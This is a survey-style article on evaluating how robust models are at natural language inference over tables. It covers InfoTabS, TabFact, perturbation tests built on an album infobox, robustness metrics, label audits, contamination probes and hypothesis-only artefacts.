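# Robustness of natural language inference over tables

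## The task, its datasets and a worked example

In natural language inference, a system receives a premise, which it must take as given, and judges whether a second statement, the hypothesis, follows from it. The hypothesis is entailed if the premise makes it true, contradicted if the premise makes it false, and neutral if the premise does not settle it. Researchers long studied the task using sentences for both the premise and the hypothesis. In tabular natural language inference, the premise is a table and the hypothesis is a sentence. Many papers call this tabular task table fact verification and name the verdicts "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information".

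A system for this task is robust if its verdicts stay correct when someone alters the table or the sentence in a controlled way. This is a stricter standard than a high score on a fixed test.

### One album, four hypotheses

*Is My Model Using the Right Evidence?* (Gupta, Bhat and colleagues, 2021) explains the task with a Wikipedia infobox about *Breakfast in America*, an album by the British band Supertramp. An infobox is the panel of facts that accompanies an article. This one has a title and two columns, with keys on the left and values on the right.

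| Breakfast in America | |
|---|---|
| Released | 29 March 1979 |
| Label | A&M |
| Producer | Peter Henderson, Supertramp |
| Genre | pop; art rock; soft rock |
| Length | 46:06 |
| Studio | The Village Recorder (Studio B) in Los Angeles |
| Recorded | May–December 1978 |

Four hypotheses go with it:

| | Hypothesis | Verdict | Rows that bear on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | Breakfast in America is a pop album with a length of 46 minutes. | entailed | Genre, Length |
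| H2 | Breakfast in America was released at the end of 1979. | contradicted | Released |
| H3 | Most of Breakfast in America was recorded in the last month of 1978. | neutral | Recorded, which leaves it open |
| H4 | Breakfast in America has 6 tracks. | neutral | none |

Deciding H1 takes two rows and a little rounding. Those two rows are its relevant rows, because nobody could decide H1 if either were missing. Deciding H2 takes a single row and the knowledge that March is not the end of a year. The Recorded row comes close to deciding H3, since it covers December 1978, but it doesn't show how the band divided its work over the eight months, so H3 is neutral. H4 is neutral too, because no row mentions tracks. The real album has ten tracks, and a Supertramp fan would call H4 false, but the correct verdict is still neutral because only the table counts as evidence.

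H2 and H4 together show why the task is difficult for a model trained on large amounts of web text. The model must use general knowledge to interpret the table, such as where March falls in the year, without relying on specific facts from training in place of the table, such as how many tracks the album has.

People also find it hard to tell neutral claims from contradicted ones, and datasets handle the distinction differently. In *FEVEROUS*, Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) discuss the claim that Shakira is Canadian, paired with evidence that describes her as a Colombian singer. The evidence doesn't strictly rule out a second nationality, but they found a neutral verdict unnatural in such cases. They told annotators to mark a claim as refuted if, given the evidence, it would mislead them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) dropped the neutral verdict from *TabFact* because their annotators agreed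 on it too seldom and easily confused it with a contradiction.

### From table to text

A language model reads a sequence of tokens, so a table must first be turned into running text, a step called flattening. *INFOTABS* (Gupta, Mehta and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the dataset that contains the album table, compared two main ways of flattening a table. One writes a sentence for every row from a fixed template, "The key of title is value", and joins the sentences into a paragraph. The fifth row of the album table becomes "The Length of Breakfast in America is 46:06". The sentences are often clumsy, but they suit models built to compare sentences. The other way keeps the keys and values as they are and adds only punctuation, as in "Genre: pop, art rock, soft rock; Length: 46:06".

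Most of these early experiments used RoBERTa-large, a 2019 language model that improved on BERT. Models of this kind encode the flattened table and the hypothesis together. A small network on top, trained on labelled examples, then classifies the pair by verdict, so the model does not write an answer.

Skill at inference over ordinary prose transfers poorly to flattened tables. Gupta and colleagues tested a RoBERTa-large model trained on MultiNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. It scored 89 percent on MultiNLI but 53.83 percent on flattened infoboxes from their standard test set, where always giving the same verdict would score 33.33 percent.

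The form of the text can also matter a great deal. In the TabFact experiments, where a guess is right half the time, BERT scored 65.1 percent when template sentences described the table row by row, and 56 to 57 percent when they described it column by column. When the cells were joined without template sentences, it scored 50.4 percent, about the same as guessing. That version also presented the column names differently, so the missing connecting words may not be the whole cause. Chen and colleagues attribute the failure to BERT's training on natural text, which contains few bare lists of cells.

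Flattening also adds an order that the table did not have. Moving the Genre row below the Length row changes nothing about the album, but it changes the text, and a language model uses the position of each token. The seven rows of the album table allow 5,040 different paragraphs with the same content. A table with 14 rows and 5 columns, about the average in TabFact, allows more than ten trillion arrangements if both rows and columns can move. Some tables, such as league tables, do have a meaningful order, and a hypothesis may depend on it, but this is rare in infoboxes.

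### InfoTabS

InfoTabS consists of 23,738 pairs of a table and a hypothesis, built on 2,540 distinct infoboxes. Crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a table and wrote three sentences about it: one true, one false, and one that might or might not be true. Three workers did this for each table, so most tables have nine hypotheses, and the three types are almost equally common. The instructions discouraged workers from merely restating a row or making a sentence false with an easy change, such as adding "not" or changing a number. In a sample that Gupta and colleagues analysed, 48.75 percent of the development examples required common sense or world knowledge, compared with 25.72 percent in MultiNLI.

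The training portion has 16,538 pairs. What made the dataset useful for the study of robustness is that it has three test sets of 1,800 pairs each:

- Alpha-1 resembles the training data in both topics and wording.
- Alpha-2 has similar tables, but experts rewrote the entailed hypotheses so that they became contradicted, and the contradicted ones so that they became entailed. They changed as few words as they could, about 2.2 per sentence on average, and left the neutral hypotheses alone. "Released in the 21st century", for instance, turns into "released before the 21st century".
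- Alpha-3 has tables on topics absent from the training data, such as diseases and festivals.

The accuracies from 2020, in percent, are the starting point for most later work on the dataset:

| | alpha-1 | alpha-2 | alpha-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 84.04 | 83.88 | 79.33 |
| RoBERTa-large, one sentence per row | 74.88 | 65.55 | 64.94 |
| RoBERTa-large, keys and values | 75.06 | 69.02 | 64.61 |

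The human row gives the share of pairs on which the majority of annotators chose the verdict that the writer of the hypothesis had intended. The annotators mostly agreed with one another, so a good part of the 16 to 21 points missing from a perfect score reflects debatable labels. In one of the paper's own examples, an infobox on dressage lists its team members as "Individual and team at international levels". The hypothesis that a dressage athlete can take part in both individual and team events is labelled neutral, though many readers would call it entailed.

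People scored within a fifth of a point of their alpha-1 result on alpha-2, so the rewritten sentences were no harder to judge. RoBERTa-large, given each table as one sentence per row, lost more than nine points, most likely because it had learned patterns of wording that no longer indicated the right answer. Such patterns were available to learn, since a hypothesis-only model, trained without any table, reached 60.48 percent on alpha-1. On alpha-3 RoBERTa-large lost about ten points, but people lost almost five, so part of that drop came from the new topics being harder. The three test sets use different tables, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the change, and averages over different examples cannot show how the model judged a particular sentence before and after it was changed.

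The key-value form scored 3.5 points higher on alpha-2 and made little difference elsewhere. However, the robustness experiments of 2021 used one sentence per row, and the baseline for them is 74.88, 65.55 and 64.94.

Newer results on InfoTabS are sparse and hard to compare with these. *CoReTab* (2026) lists 69.52 percent for the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, which handles images as well as text, after training on a broad mixture of table tasks. The model's input and training differ too much from RoBERTa's for a direct comparison, and it is small by present standards.

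### TabFact and the other datasets

TabFact is the larger dataset, and recent papers report on it more often. It has about 118,000 statements on some 16,000 Wikipedia tables, which are laid out like database tables, with many rows of the same kind and one type of entry in each column. One table lists districts in a US House of Representatives election, with the incumbent, party, result and candidates for each. It entails the statement that John E. Moss and Phillip Burton were both re-elected. Replacing Burton with George Paul Miller, who lost renomination, makes the statement false. Such tables lend themselves to counting and comparing across rows, whereas an infobox more often requires the reader to understand what a key means. A statement may also combine several facts. If it gives the total number of candidates and the number from each party, one wrong count is enough to refute it.

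Chen and colleagues had workers rewrite true statements into false ones of similar length and forbade simple negation. A BERT classifier that never saw the table scored 50.5 percent, about the same as guessing. Their best models, which did see the table, reached about 65 percent, while people scored 92.1 percent on a smaller sample.

That gap has closed. *CRAFT* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 94.7 percent on TabFact with plain prompting, which was a baseline for the paper's own method. With so few errors left, average accuracy on TabFact no longer separates good models well, and it doesn't show how the same models would perform on altered tables.

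Four other datasets bring the task closer to real fact-checking:

- Lu, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *SCITAB*, collected 1,225 claims about tables in computer science papers, with three verdicts and up to 11 steps of reasoning per claim.
- PubHealthTab, from Akhtar, Cocarascu and Simperl (2022), in *PubHealthTab*, pairs claims adapted from real public-health fact-checks with noisy tables from more than 300 websites, over half of which lack headers.
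- In FEVEROUS a system has to find its own evidence among Wikipedia's sentences and table cells before it can judge any of the 87,026 claims.
- SEM-TAB-FACTS, which Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *SemEval-2021 Task 9*, built for a research competition, takes its tables from scientific articles and also asks which cells supply the evidence.

Neutral verdicts make up about a third of InfoTabS, 29 percent of SciTab, and only about 5 percent of FEVEROUS. The neutral label matters for robustness tests that delete evidence. For example, removing the Length row from the album table should make H1 neutral. A two-verdict dataset like TabFact has no label for that outcome, so a tester who deletes evidence from it has no correct answer to compare with the model's.

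Much of the newer work on altered tables concerns table question answering, a related task in which the system answers a question such as "How long is the album?" with a value instead of a verdict. Both tasks require finding the right cells, but their scores are not interchangeable. A model that uses the wrong cell will nearly always answer a question incorrectly, but it can still pick the correct verdict by chance because there are only two or three options.

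### Two demands on a robust model

This kind of luck was visible early on. Besides BERT, Chen and colleagues tested a system that translates a statement into a small program and runs it on the table. From a sample they checked by hand, they estimated that the system's candidate programs included a correct one less than 30 percent of the time. Yet it gave the right verdict for 65 percent of statements. A system that reasoned correctly about 30 percent of statements and guessed at random between the two verdicts on the rest would get the same score.

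As a remedy, Gupta and colleagues proposed in 2021 to make a controlled change, called a perturbation, and check whether the model's verdict responds as it should. The album table illustrates the two things they require of a model.

The verdict should stay the same when an edit changes nothing relevant. The record label, A&M, has no bearing on whether this is a pop album of 46 minutes, so deleting the Label row must leave H1 entailed. In their terms, the verdict is invariant to this edit.

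When the evidence does change, the verdict should change to match, which makes it covariant with the edit. Without the Genre row, H1 becomes neutral. If the Released row reads December instead of March, H2 goes from contradicted to entailed, even though no such release took place. Editing the sentence can have the same effect. If "start" replaces "end" in H2, the original table entails it.

Either demand is easy to meet alone. A model that always predicts entailment gives the same answer however the table changes, but it gets H1 wrong when the Length row is deleted. A model that predicts neutral whenever it detects a change is right if the change removed important information, but it wrongly answers neutral on H1 when only the Label row is deleted.

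## How a perturbation test is built, labelled and scored

A perturbation test starts from an example with a known verdict. The tester chooses an edit, works out which verdicts the edit permits, applies it, checks the new label, and compares the model's predictions before and after.

For example, deleting the Length row should change the label of H1, the claim about a 46-minute pop album, from entailed to neutral. The tester removes the row, makes sure no other row gives the running time, and runs the model on the original and edited tables. A model that answers "entailed" both times fails the test, even though its first answer was right.

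*Evaluating Concurrent Robustness of Language Models Across Diverse Challenge Sets* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2023) represents a perturbation as a function π that turns a labelled example (x, y) into (π(x), π(y)). The new label is harder to produce than the new input, because a short program can edit thousands of tables but often can't determine the correct label after the edit.

Tables are easier to perturb than prose. Gupta and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the rows of an infobox are largely independent of one another, in grammar and in content. Deleting the Length row doesn't affect the Genre row, whereas deleting a sentence from a paragraph can leave a pronoun with nothing to refer to, and the deleted fact may still appear elsewhere in the text. The keys also label each value, so a program can replace one release date with another without parsing the text.

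The values in a table can't always be changed independently. If a program changed the album's release date to March 1978, the album would come out before the band began recording it. Jain, Rai and colleagues (2021) warn in *TabPert* that random shuffling produces many such tables, for instance by putting a person's death before their birth. A hypothesis about that person's age would then have no sensible verdict. Rules can catch some of these cases, but the constraints vary too much between topics to list in full.

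### Which changes of verdict an edit permits

The table below gives the verdicts that each edit permits, mostly following the rules that Gupta and colleagues set for InfoTabS in 2021.

| Edit | Entailed may become | Contradicted may become | Neutral may become |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a row, relevance unknown | entailed, neutral | contradicted, neutral | neutral |
| Delete a relevant row | neutral | neutral | neutral |
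| Delete an irrelevant row | entailed | contradicted | neutral |
| Insert a row with a new key | entailed | contradicted | any verdict |
| Update one value in a row | any verdict | contradicted, neutral | any verdict |
| Reorder the rows | entailed | contradicted | neutral |
| Change the hypothesis, label-preserving | entailed | contradicted | left out |
| Change the hypothesis, label-flipping | contradicted | entailed | left out |
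| Swap a fact between two tables, along with its hypothesis | entailed | contradicted | left out |
| Change a fact by hand to flip the verdict | contradicted | entailed | left out |

Any other change of prediction is an invalid transition, and so is a failure to change where the table requires one.

Some entries are conventions. Gupta and colleagues count a change from contradiction to entailment as invalid when a value is updated, although a randomly chosen value could, in rare cases, cause one. They left neutral hypotheses out of the last four kinds of edit because most neutral hypotheses concern facts missing from the table, so changing their labels would require new rows.

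Even careful testers make mistakes when they derive verdicts. To illustrate insertion, Gupta and colleagues add a row listing the album's four singles and conclude that H4, which claims the album has six tracks, is now contradicted. But an album with four singles can have six tracks, so H4 should stay neutral. A row giving the number of tracks as ten would have contradicted it.

The test in the first row of the table is lenient, because a model that never changes its prediction passes it. Usually only one or two rows matter to a hypothesis, so most random deletions remove an irrelevant row. To require a changed prediction, the tester has to know which rows are relevant, and that takes human labour. Gupta and colleagues had crowdworkers mark the relevant rows. In 82.4 percent of cases, at least three of the five workers chose the same ones.

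A row can also seem relevant without being necessary. Suppose the hypothesis is that *Breakfast in America* is a jazz album that is 46 minutes long. An annotator might well mark both Genre and Length as relevant, but the Genre row alone refutes the claim, so deleting Length leaves it contradicted. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) make necessity an explicit condition in *TrustDABench*, a newer benchmark for questions about spreadsheets and data files. They accept that a deletion makes a question unanswerable only if the remaining data provide no other way to reach the answer.

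A test can also apply several edits in sequence. Two deletions permit the same label changes as one, but a deletion followed by an insertion permits far more, since the deletion can change an entailed hypothesis to neutral and the insertion can then change it to contradicted. Permitting more label changes makes the test less informative, because fewer changes in a model's predictions count as errors.

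### Measures of robustness

Suppose a tester has *n* pairs, each an original example and its perturbed version. The model classifies *a* of the originals correctly, *b* of the perturbed versions, and both members of *k* pairs. It makes an invalid transition in *v* pairs. If the tester also produces many equivalent versions of each table, *w* is the number of examples the model classifies correctly on every version.

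| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy drop | (a − b) / n |
| Invalid-transition rate | v / n |
| Pair accuracy | k / n |
| Robustness accuracy | k / a |
| Worst-case accuracy | w / n |

The accuracy drop is the most common measure and can hide the most. Imagine a model that gets 80 of 100 examples right before a label-preserving edit and 80 right after it:

| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
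|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The accuracy drop is zero, but the model is right on both members of only 60 pairs. It lost a quarter of the answers it first had right, so its robustness accuracy is 75 percent. In 40 pairs its verdict changed when it should have stayed the same, so the invalid-transition rate is 40 percent. The two averages would be the same if the model had answered the same 80 examples correctly both times, so they show only that *k*, the number of pairs it gets right both times, is between 60 and 80.

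Real results show the same effect. *RobuT* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shuffled the rows of tables in a question-answering test. The accuracy of TAPAS, a BERT-based model built for tables, fell from 48.0 to 40.6 percent, a drop of 7.4 points. Its robustness accuracy was 74.8 percent, so it lost about 12 points on questions it had first got right and gained nearly 5 points on questions it had first got wrong.

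To make the counterfactual tables of Gupta and colleagues, annotators edited facts in alpha-1 tables so that the correct answer flipped while the hypothesis stayed the same. RoBERTa-large scored 72 percent on the original tables and 44 percent on the edited ones. The paired outcomes they list imply that the model was right on both versions in only about 27 percent of cases. A model that ignores the table has a pair accuracy of zero on such pairs, because it gives the same answer twice and the two correct answers differ.

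The tester can compute the invalid-transition rate without knowing the correct verdict for each example, using only the model's two predictions and the list of permitted changes. However, the rate measures only consistency. An invalid transition means that at least one of the two predictions is wrong, but both can be wrong even when the transition is permitted. For example, a model gets a perfect score on reordered tables if its predictions stay the same, even if they are all wrong.

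Some papers report a ratio that resembles robustness accuracy but doesn't track pairs. Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, divide accuracy on damaged tables by accuracy on clean ones (b/a), which would give 100 percent in the imaginary example. This ratio can also fall when a model improves. After they fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, to answer questions about damaged tables, its accuracy rose from 30.43 to 39.13 percent on those tables and from 32.61 to 55.87 percent on clean ones. Because accuracy rose more on clean tables, the ratio fell from 93 to 70 percent.

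Unequal numbers of variants can distort any of these figures. If one hypothesis has ten perturbed variants and another has one, the first counts ten times as much. Gupta and colleagues made 2,891 perturbed hypotheses from alpha-1 but scored a sample of 967, one for each original. Shi and colleagues keep all variants when they compute the share of originally correct answers that become wrong after a perturbation, and add a second measure that first averages over the variants of each question.

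Worst-case accuracy is the strictest measure. In *The Power of Order*, Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026) define it for question answering over every ordering of a table's rows and columns, with the header row kept on top. They take the model's lowest score on each question across these orderings, then average those scores. Before testing, they removed questions that depend on order (3 percent of one dataset), such as those about the last row.

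A table with eight data rows and eight columns has about 1.6 billion possible orderings, too many to test. A tester can sample some or search for bad ones, but the worst ordering found shows only that the true worst case is at least that bad. The result also depends heavily on how many orderings the tester tries, so a worst-case figure means little unless that number is reported with it. For example, a model that answers correctly 95 percent of the time on any ordering, with independent errors, would be right on all of 20 orderings only 36 percent of the time.

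### TabPert

Programs make mistakes with labels and people are slow, so one solution is to have a program make a draft and a person correct it. Jain and colleagues built TabPert for this purpose. It runs in a web browser and shows the annotator an original table beside three copies, which it has already altered by shuffling in values from other tables.

The annotator can rewrite any key or value in the copies, delete or add rows, and drag values from one table to another. A type check blocks some obvious errors, such as dropping a person's name into a date-of-birth field. The annotator can also rewrite each hypothesis and choose its new verdict from a menu.

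TabPert records how each example was made. It labels every value with seven binary digits. The first four show whether the value came from the same part of the dataset, the same category of table, the same table and the same key, with 0 for "same" and 1 for "different". If the album's length came from a film's Length row elsewhere in the test set, those digits would be 0110. The last three show whether the annotator copied the value from the original table, added it as new, or edited it. For each hypothesis, the annotator ticks the relevant rows and the strategies used to change it, which TabPert stores in six more digits.

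These records let a researcher select examples for a particular purpose. Examples where the verdict flipped because the table changed, while the hypothesis stayed the same, are a good test of whether a model relies on wording. Examples that combine a flipped verdict with values taken from the training tables can show whether the model has overfitted.

In a trial on InfoTabS, Jain and colleagues turned 47 tables into 109 counterfactual ones with 982 hypotheses. They gave annotators three copies and told them to flip verdicts by editing the table in the first and the hypothesis in the second, and to write new hypotheses for the third. RoBERTa-large scored 78.91 percent on the original set and 61.26 percent on the counterfactual set. People scored about 85 percent on both, so bad labels or confusing tables probably didn't cause the model's drop. Many perturbation studies lack this human comparison.

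### How good the labels are

A perfect model can score no higher than the share of labels that are correct. To estimate that share, Shankarampeta, Gupta and Zhang (2022), in *Enhancing Tabular Reasoning with Pattern Exploiting Training*, had a human evaluator label 100 randomly chosen examples from each of 14 sets of InfoTabS hypotheses that they had perturbed mostly automatically. They then counted how often the evaluator's labels matched the ones their rules had assigned.

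| Perturbation | Labels correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Spelling errors | 99 |
| Name | 97 |
| Negation + name | 96 |
| Number + name | 96 |
| Number + paraphrase + name | 95 |
| Paraphrase + name | 94 |
| Negation | 93 |
| Paraphrase | 89 |
| Negation + spelling errors | 88 |
| Number | 81 |
| Number + negation | 80 |
| Location | 79 |
| Number + paraphrase | 77 |
| Number + spelling errors | 77 |

At least 80 percent of labels were correct in 11 of the 14 sets. In the number plus paraphrase set, 77 percent were correct, so a perfect model would be marked wrong on nearly a quarter of the examples. The 77 percent figure is based on only 100 examples and could be off by about eight points either way.

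The rule for numbers can produce such errors because it assumes that changing the number in an entailed hypothesis makes the hypothesis false. That works for "a length of 46 minutes", but "less than 50 minutes" is still true of the album if 50 becomes 70. Shankarampeta and colleagues blame part of the problem on paraphrasing after a number was changed, which seems to have turned some contradicted hypotheses neutral. They got similar results when they corrected the labels and grammar in their samples and retested their models, but the samples were too small to reveal a difference of a few points.

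The name sets have high scores in the audit, but researchers disagree about how to label them. If "John Doe" replaces the producer's name in a true sentence about the album, Shankarampeta and colleagues label the result neutral, because the table doesn't mention John Doe. Gupta and colleagues label the same kind of substitution a contradiction. Both labels are defensible, since the Producer row gives two names and a reader may or may not take the list as complete. But a model that answers "contradicted" is right under one rule and wrong under the other, so its score on a name set depends partly on the labelling rule rather than its ability. Agreement with a single evaluator can't show which rule is better.

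Hand-made labels also contain errors. When the annotators of the flipped counterfactual tables checked one another's work, they found 88.45 percent of the labels correct for the training tables and 86.57 percent for alpha-1. Errors at that rate matter when the differences between models are small, but they can't explain a fall from 72 to 44 percent.

Recent benchmarks add more checks between editing the data and scoring a model. Shi and colleagues first ran a program that compared the two versions of the data. A language model then worked out the answer without being told what had changed, and ten experts voted on the remaining examples. An example stayed in only if at least 90 percent of its votes were for "valid". About 86 percent of the candidates passed, so the automatic checks had let through a fair number of faulty ones.

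Zhao and colleagues used human annotators for their edits from the start. To reword questions, the annotators worked with a live model and looked for phrasings that could change its answer. Scores on those sets measure how models handle hard rewordings, and probably overstate how much ordinary rewordings hurt performance.

### What counts as chance

Gupta and colleagues call RoBERTa-large's score of 44.01 percent on the flipped alpha-1 tables "close to a random prediction". Whether it is depends on what random guessing would score. They removed the neutral hypotheses, so only two verdicts can be correct, but they had trained the model on three, and it could still answer "neutral". Guessing between two verdicts scores 50 percent, and guessing among three scores 33 percent. A model that answers "neutral" on a share *u* of the examples and guesses between the other two verdicts on the rest scores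 (1 − *u*)/2.

Their hypothesis-only results give a rough idea of *u*. That model never sees the table, so it gives the same answer before and after an edit to the table. When it answers "entailed" or "contradicted", it is right on exactly one of the two versions, so its two accuracies add up to 100 percent minus its share of neutral answers. The accuracies were 60.89 and 27.68 percent, which add up to 88.57, so it answered "neutral" about 11 percent of the time. A model that answered "neutral" that often and otherwise guessed between the other two labels would score about 44 percent.

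The full model may have answered "neutral" more or less often, so its 44.01 percent could be above or below its own chance level. The hypothesis-only model's 27.68 percent is worse than any of these guesses, because the hypothesis's wording still pointed to the old label after the edit had reversed it.

Training and testing on the same two labels avoids the ambiguity, because chance accuracy is then clearly 50 percent. Shankarampeta and colleagues did this with unperturbed InfoTabS data, and RoBERTa-large scored 80.25 percent on alpha-1 and 64.66 percent on alpha-2.

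### Benchmark contamination

A model may also score well on original examples because it memorised them. This can happen through contamination, where test examples or their source pages were part of the model's training data. InfoTabS and TabFact both draw on Wikipedia and have been public for years. A model that had memorised an example might answer it correctly but fail on a perturbed version, and the drop would look the same as ordinary fragility.

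*GLEAN* (Wang, 2026) assembles a set of lightweight probes for test-data contamination. Some look directly for traces of the test data, using planted marker strings and overlapping word sequences. Others perturb the examples by rewording questions, swapping entities, reordering rows and columns, renaming headers, or replacing a value mentioned in the question with another from the same column. Memorization should help a model less as an example moves further from its published form.

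Wang applied the probes to question answering with TAPAS and TAPEX, two older models built for tables. On a sample of 1,000 questions from WikiTableQuestions, a common benchmark, replacing values lowered scores the most. TAPEX fell from 0.507 to 0.349 on F1, which gives credit for partly correct answers, and TAPAS fell from 0.290 to 0.211. Reordering columns had smaller effects. Rewording by GPT-5.2 had almost no effect on this benchmark, but it lowered TAPEX's score from 0.137 to 0.010 on TableBench, a harder one.

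In Wang's audit of 1,000 altered examples, human judges found that the original answer mostly stayed correct when questions were reworded or headers renamed, but rarely when values were replaced. If the original answer is no longer right, a model can lose points by reading the altered example correctly. This weakens the case that the large drops show memorisation, and Wang therefore treats the replacements as stress tests.

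GLEAN also includes a check for superficial clues in TabFact. A simple classifier using only features such as word overlap between statement and table, table size, and the presence of words like "not" or "most" reached 51.7 percent on 10,000 test statements, barely above guessing. These features therefore reveal little about TabFact's labels, but the check doesn't test whether the statements were in a model's training data.

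Another approach is to present each example in many forms. *The Mighty ToRR* (2025), a benchmark for reasoning over tables, uses 35 versions of the prompt per example, so a model that succeeds only on the one version it has memorised gets less than 3 percent of the credit. The paper concedes that this can't rule out contamination. Reformatting also doesn't stop a model from using facts it learned elsewhere. If a model has learned that the album *Breakfast in America* has ten tracks, it can use that fact however the table is laid out. Only a table that gives a different number can show whether the model follows the table or what it learned before.

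## Changes to the wording of the hypothesis

A model can often guess the verdict on an InfoTabS hypothesis without seeing the table, because true, false and undecided sentences tend to use different words. A model that relies on these patterns may keep its verdict after an edit changes the sentence's meaning. Researchers have measured how well the wording alone predicts the verdict, and have edited hypotheses to test whether models that see the table respond correctly.

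### Guessing without the table

In their 2020 experiments, Gupta and colleagues took the table away in three ways. Some models received only the hypothesis. Another received the phrase "to be or not to be" in place of every table. A third received a real table picked at random, so a claim about an album might come with the infobox of a city. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | Premise | alpha-1 | alpha-2 | alpha-3 |
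|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | none | 60.61 | 45.89 | 45.89 |
| BERT-base | none | 63.45 | 49.65 | 50.45 |
| RoBERTa-large | none | 60.48 | 48.26 | 48.89 |
| RoBERTa-large | "to be or not to be" | 59.78 | 48.91 | 46.37 |
| RoBERTa-large | random table | 65.11 | 52.55 | 50.21 |
| RoBERTa-large | correct table | 74.88 | 65.55 | 64.94 |

Always giving the same verdict would score 33.33 percent. The support vector machine, an older type of classifier, used only the single words and two-word sequences in each hypothesis. It was not pre-trained on web text, so it had no prior information about particular albums or films, yet it matched the hypothesis-only RoBERTa-large on alpha-1. Wording patterns are therefore enough to explain a score of about 60 percent, even if RoBERTa-large also drew on some facts from Wikipedia.

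Gupta and colleagues recommend the random-table model as the baseline for later work because it scored highest without relevant evidence. The correct table adds only 9.77 points to that baseline on alpha-1. It isn't clear why a wrong table should help. BERT-base, a smaller model, came within two points of the same score with no table, so the advantage may come more from training than from the random tables.

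On alpha-2, where experts had switched the entailed and contradicted hypotheses by changing a word or two, the accuracy of the hypothesis-only RoBERTa-large fell to 48.26 percent. That is still well above the third expected from guessing, probably because the experts left the neutral hypotheses unchanged, and the model could still predict the verdict from their wording. If it recognised three quarters of the neutral hypotheses, for example, it was right on only about 35 percent of the entailed and contradicted ones.

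The model given the correct table had the same weakness. Its F1 score for a verdict combines the share of that verdict's examples it finds with how often it is right when it gives that verdict. Between alpha-1 and alpha-2, this score rose from 77.85 to 80.36 for neutral hypotheses, but fell from 74.69 to 57.06 for entailed ones and from 69.85 to 62.14 for contradicted ones.

### Where the patterns come from

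Researchers call these patterns annotation artefacts because they come from the way people wrote the examples. InfoTabS workers could easily write a neutral hypothesis by mentioning something the table doesn't cover, or by speculating. One neutral hypothesis about the band Jefferson Starship is that it won many awards. Another, about the Canadian city of Kamloops, names the politician who would "most likely" replace the mayor. A reader can guess that both are neutral without looking at the tables.

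False sentences tend to share certain patterns of wording. One in the dataset adds "only in the U.S." to a true statement about the body that governs dressage. Earlier work on other datasets had found that "no" and "not" often signal a contradiction, and the instructions for InfoTabS discouraged workers from adding such words. Instructions like these can only remove patterns that the designers anticipate.

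Workers' individual styles probably matter too. About 40 workers wrote roughly 90 percent of the dataset, and everyone who wrote hypotheses for alpha-1 had also written some for the training set. Gupta and colleagues matched the mix of workers across these sets so that no prolific worker would distort one of them, but this meant a worker's favourite phrases could appear in both training and testing.

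However, style can't be the whole explanation. Workers who contributed to the training set also wrote 1,647 of the 1,800 hypotheses in alpha-3, where the hypothesis-only RoBERTa-large scored just 48.89 percent. The main difference in alpha-3 is its topics, so many of the patterns must be tied to topics. For instance, a claim about winning awards may help predict the label for musicians and films but is unlikely to come up for diseases.

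### Edits to the content of a sentence

A hypothesis-only score shows that clues exist, but a model that also has the table may not depend on them. To test this, Gupta and colleagues edited hypotheses in 2021 while leaving the tables as they were. The experts who made alpha-2 had mostly changed small function words, such as "in" to "before". The new edits changed names, numbers, dates, descriptive phrases and quantifiers such as "most" and "every", or added a negation. Four of the paper's examples use H1 and H2 from the album table:

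| Original | Edit | Old verdict | New verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| H1, a pop album of 46 minutes | add that Peter Henderson produced it | entailed | entailed |
| H1 | change 46 minutes to 56 | entailed | contradicted |
| H2, released at the end of 1979 | add "not" | contradicted | entailed |
| H2 | change 1979 to 1989 | contradicted | contradicted |

A program parsed each sentence, found the expressions it could change and made all the label-preserving edits. It could also make many true sentences false, for example by replacing a name with a random name of the same type. It couldn't reliably make a false sentence true, because that requires the correct fact from the table, so an expert made those edits by hand.

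Numbers after words like "over" and "under" needed a special rule, based on a property called monotonicity. In the paper's example, the film *Bridesmaids* lasts 125 minutes, and the hypothesis that it runs for over 3 hours is false.

| Hypothesis | Limit in minutes | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| over 4 hours | 240 | contradicted |
| over 3 hours (original) | 180 | contradicted |
| over 2½ hours | 150 | contradicted |
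| over 2 hours | 120 | entailed |
| over 1 hour | 60 | entailed |

Let *L* be the length in the table and *N* the number in the hypothesis. "Over *N*" is true when *L* > *N*. If the claim is false, then *L* ≤ *N*, so raising *N* keeps it false. The program can therefore change 3 hours to 4 without checking the film's length. Lowering *N* can make the claim true. In this example it is still false at 2½ hours but true at 2, so the program would need the table to determine the new verdict.

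The same reasoning gives a rule for each group of words:

| Words before the number | A false claim stays false if the number | A true claim stays true if the number |
|---|---|---|
| over, more than, after | rises | falls |
| under, less than, before | falls | rises |

To flip a verdict, Gupta and colleagues changed the number by a large amount in the opposite direction, usually by halving or doubling it, and corrected the failures by hand. Halving the number in the claim that the film runs for over 3 hours makes the claim true, because the film is longer than 90 minutes. A claim of over 5 hours would still be false after halving, because the film is shorter than two and a half hours.

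### Did the model respond to the edits?

The edits to alpha-1 produced 1,203 label-preserving and 1,688 label-flipping hypotheses. Gupta and colleagues tested the models without further training, on samples that left out neutral hypotheses. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Model | Original | Label-preserving | Label-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large with table | 68.94 | 69.56 | 51.48 |
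| Hypothesis-only | 63.52 | 60.27 | 31.02 |

The results in the label-preserving column are not very informative on their own, since a model that ignored the edits would also keep its accuracy. In the label-flipping column, the model with the table lost more than 17 points.

On flipped pairs, a model that never changes its prediction can be right on only one version of each pair, so its accuracies on the two versions can't add up to more than 100 percent. The hypothesis-only model's accuracies add up to 94.54, as one would expect from a model that rarely changes its prediction, or changes it in the wrong direction about as often as the right one. The full model's add up to 120.42, so if the two columns cover the same pairs, it was right on both versions at least 20 percent of the time.

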